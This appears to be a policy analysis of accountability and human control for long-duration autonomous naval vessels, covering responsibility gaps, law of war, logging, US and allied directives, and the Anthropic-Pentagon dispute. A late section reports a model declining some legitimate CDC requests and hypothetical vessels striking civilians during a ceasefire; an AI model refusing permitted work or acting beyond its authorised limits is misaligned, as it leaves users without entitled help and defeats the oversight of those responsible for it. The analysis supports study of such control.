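Shorter turns at the screen are the best-supported remedy for declining attention. Mackworth found that breaks and shorter sessions improved detection, but MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that Predator drone operators worked shifts of up to 12 hours. The main drawback of shorter turns is that they require more people. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four people working 40 hours each. If they spend alternate half hours on other work, the post needs more than eight people. More frequent handovers also create more chances to forget to pass something on.

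Exercises with injected faults address both rare signals and lost skills. A supervisor might see a simulated engine failure or a wrongly labelled ship several times a week. Airport security agencies already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. According to the National Research Council chapter, people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and those who train with frequent signals still do better when signals later become rare. But if a real fault comes every 500 hours and a simulated one every four, more than 99% of faults will be drills, and operators may start to treat real ones casually. They should have to respond fully before learning whether a fault was real, and the exercise software should be unable to send commands to a live weapon.

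Alerts by exception let people do other things until the software detects a problem. This suits human abilities better than constant watching, and the fast responses to prompts in the MIT study are encouraging. But an alert can't help with a problem the software fails to detect. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the most automated version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, yet unnoticed problems still contributed to a 36% reduction in predicted capacity.

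False alarms also take up operators' time. In the earlier example, a detector for unfamiliar vessels gave five false alarms a day per boat. At that rate, an operator with 12 boats would get one every 24 minutes on average, and handling them at five minutes each would take five hours a day.

Giving each person fewer platforms shortens queues but can make boredom worse. Hart's participants had only four vehicles each and very little to do. A sensible compromise is to set the number by the worst simultaneous emergency the navy expects, then fill the quiet hours with related work, such as reviewing images or planning maintenance. If all the boats might need help at once, help must start within 15 minutes, and each boat takes five minutes, the limit is four boats per person.

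### How many people an uncrewed system needs

If each person supervises four boats, a fleet of 12 needs three supervisors on watch at all times, or about 13 on the payroll. If two people share each post, alternating half hours at the screen, the fleet needs about 25. Neither figure allows for leave or training, or includes mechanics and the analysts who study the sensor data.

Existing drones need many people to operate and maintain them. Galdorisi's *U.S. Navy Pushes 'Edge of the Envelope' to Enhance USV Autonomy* cites US Air Force estimates of about 168 people for a Predator, 180 for a Reaper and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. People direct these aircraft closely and service them often, so a self-steering boat should need fewer. However, Galdorisi notes that when a Navy ship launches uncrewed craft, their operators and technicians have to live aboard that ship, where each needs a bunk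 and meals.

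## Who answers for what a platform does alone

If an uncrewed vessel sinks a fishing boat after seven weeks at sea, the survivors will want to know who was responsible. On a crewed warship, the answer starts with the captain, but here the candidates include the commander who sent the vessel, the officer on watch ashore, the company that wrote the software and the state that owns the vessel. Each of the people involved can point to something they didn't know or couldn't control.

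### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the rule that people are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them. Under this rule, an operator who runs a machine as the manual describes usually accepts the consequences, and the manufacturer answers if the machine behaves in some other way. But neither can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning while it works, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, so nobody will answer for some of the harm they do.

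One example is a rover on Mars, which radio signals take 20 minutes to reach. If a technician steers it into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, who had too little control because of the delay and the dust. If the rover steers itself into the hole, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing, its programmer can deny responsibility too.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war crimes. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft run by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The argument has five steps:

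1. Using a weapon is ethical only if someone can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not to blame, because the order to launch did not determine which target the weapon chose.
4. The machine is not to blame, because punishment requires suffering and no foreseeable machine can suffer in the right way.
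5. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be held responsible.

The third step is the weakest for today's platforms. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and that the same may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. His argument applies only to a machine that chooses in some stronger sense. A vehicle that compares engine noise with a list of ship types is much closer to artillery. An AI agent that planned its own attacks would be a harder case.

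### Who could answer instead

The most direct answer is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy. A commander who sends a vessel with poorly tested software into a busy fishing ground makes a bad decision at launch, even though nobody can predict which boat it will sink.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This ensures that someone is always responsible, and gives that person good reason to ask hard questions before launch, because their career is at stake. The agreement would be a fair basis for dismissing an admiral but a poor one for imprisoning them, because it doesn't remove Sparrow's worry about punishing people for things they couldn't control.

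Developers can answer for defects, such as a clock error or a classifier that they trained on too few fishing boats. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, narrows this liability. A military contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. GAO's findings on the Orca suggest that a contractor could change the software without the Navy being able to see what it had done. A contractor that did so might struggle to use the *Boyle* defense.

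States can answer for their forces even when nobody can identify a guilty individual. State responsibility is also the least affected by the passage of time, because the state remains after the people involved have changed jobs.

### What long duration changes

Matthias traces the gap mainly to learning. A navy can remove that cause by freezing a vessel's models before departure. In the earlier constructed case, the underwater vehicle sank a transport during a ceasefire. It had learned nothing since launch, yet its commander lacked both current knowledge and control. A long unattended deployment can therefore create a similar gap without any learning. Matthias also notes that an agent's creator may hear of a fault too late to intervene.

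The people responsible for a platform may also leave their posts during its mission. Suppose three people matter most: the commander who wrote the orders, the head of the watch team and the engineer who approved the software. If each holds the post for two years and they leave at unrelated times, there is a 12% chance that at least one will leave during a 30-day mission. The chance rises to 33% for 90 days and 88% for a year, the mission length DARPA has set as a goal for Defiant.

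Suppose a commander chooses a patrol area for an autonomous vessel in January, when the fishing fleet is in port. In February an engineer sends the vessel an update that makes it quicker to label small boats as hostile, having tested it for a different sea. In March a new commander renews the vessel's permission to use weapons without studying the original orders. In April the vessel sinks a trawler. Several people could have prevented this, but none of them had the job of putting the facts together.

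Crewed ships keep responsibility clear through a formal handover from one captain to the next. An uncrewed vessel could have one named officer responsible for it at all times, and each new officer would check the orders, software version and patrol area before taking over. Devitt's advance control directive would give that officer a document to check. If the vessel is out of contact during the handover, the outgoing officer should remain answerable for its orders until the next contact, because the successor can't change them before then.

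### What the law requires of commanders and states

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or refer them for investigation.

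The doctrine of command responsibility fits an uncrewed vessel badly because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and under current law software can't commit one. The doctrine still covers the people involved. If a mission planner deliberately put hospital ships on the target list and the commander ignored a warning about it, both could be guilty.

Prosecutors could also directly charge the person who launched the vessel. They would have to prove that this person meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, recklessly accepted the risk. Careless planning alone usually falls short of a war crime, so a criminal court may acquit a commander even if the navy would be right to dismiss them.

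A person might also be guilty of failing to stop an attack. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces work on this question by researcher Marta Bo, using the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. A supervisor who sees this on a live link and does nothing bears heavy responsibility. If the vessel makes contact only once a day, nobody ashore can stop the first attack. But a supervisor who learns of that attack at the next contact and lets the patrol continue has both knowledge and control when the second attack happens.

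Changes of command further complicate responsibility. In 2003, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled, by three to two, that commanders are not liable for crimes their subordinates committed before the commanders took over. By analogy, an officer who takes command of a vessel in week six would not answer for an attack in week five, but could answer for leaving dangerous orders in force afterward.

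SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm peace research institute, describes state responsibility as a collective form of accountability that complements criminal trials. A state answers for what its armed forces do. An injured state can claim reparation without proving that any individual had criminal intent, but it must show that the other state broke a rule. Many rules of war require only feasible precautions, so if a navy took all of them and its vessel still sank a trawler, the state may not have broken any rule.

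States sometimes compensate victims without accepting legal liability. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States never accepted legal liability, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

In the ceasefire case, the state would probably have to answer for the sinking even though no individual had committed a war crime. An enemy naval transport remains a military target during a ceasefire, but sinking it broke the agreement to stop fighting.

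### How far ahead a commander can take precautions

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also try to minimize civilian harm and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. These detailed rules apply directly to attacks that may affect civilians on land. For war at sea, the treaty has a more general requirement to take "all reasonable precautions". The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

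Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can do all this before launch. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because people must make the legal judgments and have no part in choosing the target after that. On this view, the user must make sure before activation that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

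The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits, including on the type of target. It would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, because other targets can quickly lose their military role. For example, a ferry that carries troops on day 3 of a patrol may be a lawful target, but it may be carrying refugees by day 17.

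Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies that nobody can complete the verification at launch, because the duty applies to the particular object the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't show that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a truck. Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the checks. With Israel's Harpy, people decide beforehand that hostile air-defense radars are lawful targets, and the weapon carries out much of the remaining verification.

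Sari argues that the law must therefore either let machines do part of the verification or rule out autonomous weapons altogether, and neither the ICRC nor most states take the second view. Jensen (2020) goes further in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, arguing that the rules prescribe an analysis but don't require a human to do it. SIPRI (2023) found a middle position among states, which seem to agree that commanders may rely on autonomous functions within limits.

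Sari's reading of verification is the more convincing. Britain's military manual, for example, requires constant review of target lists, because an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. But this reading doesn't make a long patrol easier to justify. Once the vessel has found a target, someone still has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Sari describes three ways to do this:

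- The vessel can send its data to a person, which takes a working link.
- The machine can make the judgment, although Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI is not up to it.
- The vessel can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

A vessel that makes contact once a day can use only the last of these. That could work in empty ocean, but in a fishing ground the vessel would rarely be able to fire. It also doesn't address a ceasefire that hasn't been relayed to the vessel. If peace talks were under way at launch, a ceasefire was foreseeable, and in the ICRC's view the commander should have planned for one. In Sari's view, the duty to verify still applied on day 10. Under either view, a commander can't rely on the day 0 orders alone.

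### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries its external marks, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and has a crew under armed forces discipline. An uncrewed vessel can easily meet the first two conditions, but it can meet the other two only if the officer and crew are allowed to be off the vessel.

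In its legal handbook, the US Navy takes the flexible view that a warship's crew can work remotely. This is reasonable for a vessel that people supervise continuously, since the definition of a warship doesn't expressly require the crew to be aboard. It is harder to defend for a vessel that nobody can reach for 12 days at a time. The officer's orders still govern such a vessel, but the people ashore are not its crew in the ordinary sense.

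Whether an armed drone vessel is a warship matters most in wartime, because under the traditional rules only warships may attack or capture other ships at sea. If it isn't one, a navy could argue that it is a weapon belonging to the ship that launched it. That argument is plausible for a torpedo-sized craft near the launching ship, but weak for a 180-foot vessel on its own in another ocean.

In peacetime, warships and other government ships on noncommercial service are immune from other states' jurisdiction. An unarmed drone vessel can therefore have immunity without being a warship, if it counts as a ship. The convention doesn't define "ship", so it is debatable whether small craft qualify.

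In December 2016, the crew of the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, were recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese navy boat took one of them. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping, and returned it five days later.

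Iran seized Saildrones, small American surveillance boats powered by wind and sun, twice in 2022. In late August, a Revolutionary Guard ship started towing one in the Persian Gulf and released it about four hours later, after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Days later, an Iranian warship took two more in the Red Sea and kept them overnight. Iranian state media said the two had been abandoned in a shipping route. US officials said cameras were missing when the Navy got the boats back.

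Both countries' explanations relied on nobody being aboard to contradict them. The United States could respond quickly because its ships were close enough to see or reach the seizures. A vessel alone in mid-ocean might miss its next contact, and its owners would not know whether it had sunk, broken down or been stolen. In a war, immunity would not help, because an enemy may capture or sink government ships.

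### The evidence an investigation needs

Whoever is responsible in principle, investigators still have to establish what happened. The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons recognizes many causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch lists in a review of the policy. Each leaves different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would help reveal it |
|---|---|
| Human error | Every order in force, with its author and the time the vessel received it |
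| Coding error | The exact software version and its settings |
| Lost communications | A record of messages sent, received and missed |
| Jamming or spoofing | Raw radio and satellite-navigation signals |
| Decoys | Original images and sonar recordings, not only the labels |
| Unanticipated situation | Warnings from the software's detector of unfamiliar inputs |

A target selection log should also include the objects the software considered, the score it gave each label, the threshold for firing and the result of each safety check. Scores don't explain why a neural network mistook a trawler for a patrol boat, but investigators can look for the cause by rerunning the decision with the original images and the same software, changing one thing at a time. If removing the glare from an image changes the label to "trawler", glare was probably part of the cause. A later software version may give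 a different result, so the navy has to keep every version it has sent to sea.

A vessel with eight cameras, each recording five megabits a second, produces about 430 gigabytes of video a day, or 39 terabytes in 90 days. If it had ten terabytes of storage, it would start overwriting its oldest video after 23 days. If the vessel sank a fishing boat on day 10 and reported the target as a patrol boat, the evidence could be overwritten before anyone questioned the report. The software should therefore lock the recordings from before and after any use of force.

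Sending everything home isn't practical either. A one-megabit-per-second satellite link that is open for ten minutes a day carries 75 megabytes, less than a five-thousandth of a day's video. But that is enough for the decision log and several still images of each of 20 vessels. The platform could also send a digital fingerprint of the rest, a short code that would reveal later tampering. Devitt suggests a logbook that compresses uneventful stretches and highlights changes or ambiguity, which would help a tired supervisor. The full record should stay on board, because the software that misjudged an encounter might also judge it uneventful.

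A vessel's logs may be lost if it sinks, and an enemy who captures it could use them to learn how to deceive the rest of the fleet. Engineers can encrypt the logs or make the vessel erase them when someone opens the casing, but erasing them also destroys evidence that might convict or clear the vessel's commander. Encrypting the logs and sending the most important parts home early is a better compromise.

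Secrecy also limits who can see the surviving records. The navy under suspicion usually holds the logs, and it has legitimate reasons to hide its sensors' range and its target lists. It may also want to hide a mistake. Investigators with security clearance from outside the chain of command could examine the full record and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details.

### What aviation investigators do differently

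Under international civil aviation rules, accident investigators aim only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. This makes pilots and engineers more willing to admit mistakes. The US Air Force often runs two investigations after a serious crash. One is for safety and protects confidential testimony, while the other produces a report for the public and for possible legal action. Navies could do the same for uncrewed vessels, with both teams using the same logs.

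Airliners also show the value of sending some data before a loss. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took nearly two years to recover its recorders from the seabed. But the aircraft had automatically transmitted 24 maintenance messages, which within days pointed investigators to a problem with its airspeed readings.

Existing recorders don't suit long missions. An airliner's flight data recorder typically keeps about 25 hours of data. On large merchant ships, the capsule that floats free in a sinking has to hold only the last 48 hours, though a separate recorder inside the ship keeps 30 days. If a software update on day 20 introduced a fault that caused an attack on day 70, the update would fall outside all three periods.

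Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes that didn't end in accidents. According to the Arms Control Association, a draft US defense bill would require records of target selection and a repository of military incidents.

Sharing such a repository among allies would reveal rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault causes a near miss once in 3,000 days of operation. A navy with ten vessels at sea would see one every 300 days on average, and might dismiss it as a fluke. Five such navies using the same software would together see one every 60 days. They would also have to report total operating days, since a drop in incidents could mean either that the software is safer or that the vessels are sailing less. The benefit shrinks if each navy uses different software, though reports about fouled sensors or confusing handovers would still help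 them all.

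## National rules for approving, changing and withdrawing systems

A near-miss report can prevent an accident only if someone has the authority to change the vessel's software, shorten its patrols or recall it. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 contains the main rules on who may approve an autonomous weapon and which changes need new approval. Officials approve a type of weapon, and commanders then decide how long each one stays deployed.

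### How a weapon gets approved

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding review. The Department of Defense directive lists what they must verify:

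| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations of the equipment, training and doctrine have shown that people can do so |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else to stop or get more input | Not listed separately |
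| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions |
| Correction | Not listed | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

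The directive doesn't define "appropriate" judgment, so officials can accept an hour-old human decision for one weapon and a month-old decision for another. Supporters value this flexibility because missile defense and a long patrol need different kinds of supervision. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, wants a firmer requirement of meaningful human control.

Requiring quick reprogramming makes sense for a missile in a depot but helps less with a vessel at sea. A two-gigabyte replacement for the vessel's classifier would take 27 days to arrive over a satellite link that carries 75 megabytes a day. Reviewers could also check how quickly a commander can disable the weapons, which requires sending only a very short message.

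### Which systems avoid senior review

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews, though they still need testing, legal review and ordinary acquisition approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment ("materiel") as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
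- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jammers

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks, as the one for crewed ships is, so a navy could use it for a gun that fires at a single slow boat. But it still requires an operator who can intervene. A submerged vehicle with 12 days between contacts has no such operator, so an autonomous weapon that defends it should go through senior review.

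A surface vessel is a harder case because it may have a good link one day and lose it to jamming the next. The directive defines supervised weapons by what they are designed to do, so a program office might argue that a weapon with an override still qualifies when no operator can use it. That would defeat the purpose of requiring supervision. The vessel could instead lock its weapons whenever the link fails. An enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link, but losing an uncrewed ship may be better than letting it fire unsupervised.

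The directive excludes mines, which have one of the longest delays between a human decision and the use of force. It also excludes unarmed platforms, even though a 180-foot ship with failed steering can sink a trawler. Other safety and acquisition rules cover such a ship, but the three senior officials don't review it under this directive. If the Navy put missiles in Defiant's deck cells, the directive would apply, but senior review would depend on whether an operator or the ship's software selected the targets.

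The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. However, the directive sets no time limit on the waiver, so a vessel that enters service under it during an emergency could stay in service after the emergency ends.

### When a change requires a new review

A modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if the modification takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Under the directive, this could happen if the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before. The directive doesn't list the length of a deployment among these changes.

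Suppose officials approve an armed autonomous vessel for three-day patrols, and the Navy later wants 90-day patrols with the same software, waters and targets. If the vessel has a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours, its chance of finishing a patrol without a failure falls from 93% to 12%. The Navy could argue that the mission is the same but longer. Officials would have good reason to call it a new mission, but the text is ambiguous.

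The directive also requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification. A 90-day patrol is hard to reconcile with that duty if no test lasted more than three days. It would be simpler for each approval to state the longest permitted deployment and interval between contacts, and to require a new review before either is increased.

Frequent updates raise a similar problem. Suppose each of 12 monthly updates changes the classifier's answer for a different 3% of ships. Each change may look minor, but after a year the answer has changed for 36% of ships. Under the directive, the baseline for a modified weapon is the version that officials approved, so the changes should count together. Somebody has to keep comparing the current software with that version, or every update may pass as a small change from the previous month's software.

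Changes that don't need senior review still need testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must check that any further changes haven't weakened critical safety features. They also examine new operating states. If an update added a state in which a vessel that loses contact loiters with its weapons disabled, for example, testers would check that state and the ways into and out of it, including whether the weapons stay disabled after a restart. If the update changes how the vessel switches between states, they may have to retest the whole system.

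This rule suits long missions because a vessel at sea for months will go through more unusual sequences of states. But much of the work depends on DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, which has shrunk.

The service that owns the weapon must also monitor changes in its design and surroundings that call for more testing. This could reveal that a vessel has moved into waters where its classifier performs badly. The directive doesn't specify a response if the problem is serious. It sets no expiry date for approvals and no procedure for revoking them. A commander can stop using a weapon, and the Pentagon's AI principles require people to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but no one is required to withdraw a system after a set number of near misses. Civil aviation regulators, by contrast, can ground an entire aircraft type until its maker fixes a fault.

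The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would also need a role in this process. The 2023 directive gives development duties to the military departments, defense agencies and U.S. Special Operations Command. If the new command buys its own platforms as well as using them, an updated directive should specify who submits them for review.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of the directive. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 edition remains the best available guide. An unpublished update may exist, and Congress's defense committees may learn of it first because a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify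 them within 30 days of changing the directive.

An annual review makes sense because AI is changing quickly. But a vessel that met DARPA's goal of a year at sea could leave under one edition and return under the next. The update should specify whether new limits apply to vessels already at sea and, if so, how soon commanders must send them.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but neither definition includes a length of time. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Engineers usually add "for a specified period". Without a stated period, an official could call a system reliable for a month on the basis of an hour-long test.

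Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A supervised boat with a good link could meet that definition, but a vehicle that is out of contact for 12 days meets it only if the correction can wait until day 12. Fixing a faulty camera may be able to wait that long, but stopping a vehicle that is sinking ships during a ceasefire can't.

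The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for making sure AI use respects the law and civil liberties. It doesn't address who is responsible for a vessel when its commander changes during a mission.

The rules for suppliers are more specific. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. These rules would help with systems like the Orca drone submarine, whose software the Navy could not inspect.

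As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A similar time limit on the emergency waiver would improve the weapons directive.

Preventing a supplier from switching off a vessel's software protects the mission, but a supplier that finds a dangerous fault must then persuade the Navy to act. The memorandum sets no deadline for suppliers to report such faults. A contract for a long-duration platform should require the supplier to report them at once and explain how long the platform can safely keep running, information that the Patriot's users at Dhahran never had about their system.

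The White House argues that earlier administrations created too much bureaucracy and depended too heavily on single suppliers. The privacy group EPIC disagrees. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Much depends on the updated directive for weapons. In July, Just Security published an argument for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

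### The Senate's draft defense bill

Congress could put stronger rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the 2027 defense bill has provisions on terminating engagements, fail-safes, records of target selection and a repository of military incidents. A law would be harder to weaken than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive by itself.

How much these provisions would help on a long mission depends on their final wording. A submerged vehicle out of contact can't comply if a person must always be able to stop an engagement, but if an automatic stop is enough, it could comply by locking its weapons when its authorization expires. A fail-safe rule would also need to allow different fallbacks, because none is safe in every situation.

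Records and an incident repository would be useful under almost any wording, and could support a rule that suspends a weapon after a set number of serious near misses. The committee's text would not bind the Pentagon until both chambers passed the same bill and it became law. That had not happened when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 defense budget.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

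The memorandum's supplier rules followed a dispute over what an AI company may forbid the military to do with its product. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

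In February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. When the company refused, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. None of the vessels described earlier is publicly known to run on Claude, but a navy that relied on any outside company's model for long patrols would face the same question of who may restrict or withdraw it.

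Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon this based on the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. The limits of sea trials and the Pentagon's own exclusion of generative AI from its 2024 test manual support some of this caution.

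The Pentagon replied that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use lawful tools. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto. A good argument for this position is that commanders answer for an operation and know its purpose, while a supplier may know neither the target nor the alternatives. However, even if a contract allows every lawful use, the Pentagon would still have to establish through its own reviews that a model is reliable enough for a particular use.

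Pentagon officials also raised the concern that the model might stop working when troops needed it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions to the restrictions. An exception granted this way could not reach a vessel out of contact, so the vessel's commander would have to get any exception before departure.

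The evidence before the California court didn't support the fear of remote interference. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also can't see what users ask the model. The restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Michael also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The court accepted that deployed models are static and don't degrade by themselves. But on a long patrol, even a static model can become less reliable if conditions shift away from those in its training data (distribution shift).

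A model can also refuse a task without remote interference. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. A vessel alone at sea might have to wait until its next contact for a similar fix, so testers should check for unwanted refusals before it leaves.

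The Pentagon has a better argument about future versions. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one, which gives it some influence over what the next version will do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's answer that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

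Independent testing of each new version reduces this risk. The Pentagon and cloud companies already test new Claude models before approving them for operational use. But testing can miss a rare refusal or targeting error. Other companies' models carry the same risk, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### What the courts have decided

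Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and two courts reached opposite results:

| Question | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the designation rest on? | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| How can Anthropic affect the model? | It has no access to deployed models | It shapes each new version through training |
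| Was the government retaliating for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage and that it didn't cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

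Judge Lin, who decided the California case, agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but found the broader penalties illegal. She blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with her reading of Section 3252, because that law defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly.

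The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed decisions in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but the split between the judges makes a rehearing plausible.

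The courts have not decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and they have not set a rule for a model that is already at sea. The two sides are closer on the second question than their public argument suggests. Anthropic says it has no remote "kill switch", and the memorandum bars suppliers from having one. They disagree mainly over the terms a supplier can set before deployment and how it trains later versions.

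Governments can also withdraw a model, which is harder during a long mission. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A vessel that left on a one-year mission just before such an order would still be using the model six months after the deadline, unless it returned early or engineers replaced the model by satellite. A navy should therefore keep an approved replacement ready and decide in advance whether a removal order requires a vessel to come home.

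### How Britain and Australia differ

Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, so unlike the US weapons directive, it can apply to the navigation software of an unarmed ship. Major defence organizations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. Under the policy, assurance continues throughout a system's life.

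This approach suits long missions better in one respect, because a dangerous navigation fault can receive attention even if no weapon is involved. But JSP 936 is a general AI policy and sets no maximum deployment length or interval between contacts. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in attacks, which can include setting a weapon's limits in advance. Like US policy, it leaves how old those limits may become to judgment.

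The British government defends this flexibility and says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee criticized the lack of an official definition and urged the government to adopt one, but the government declined. Without a definition, outsiders can't easily tell whether a vessel that was given permission to fire a month earlier would count as fully autonomous.

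Australia told UN delegates in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control" with many layers, including legal review, testing, operator training, rules of engagement and an evaluation after each use. If tests miss a fault, a commander may still limit the damage through the orders for a mission, and the evaluation can lead to changes before the next mission.

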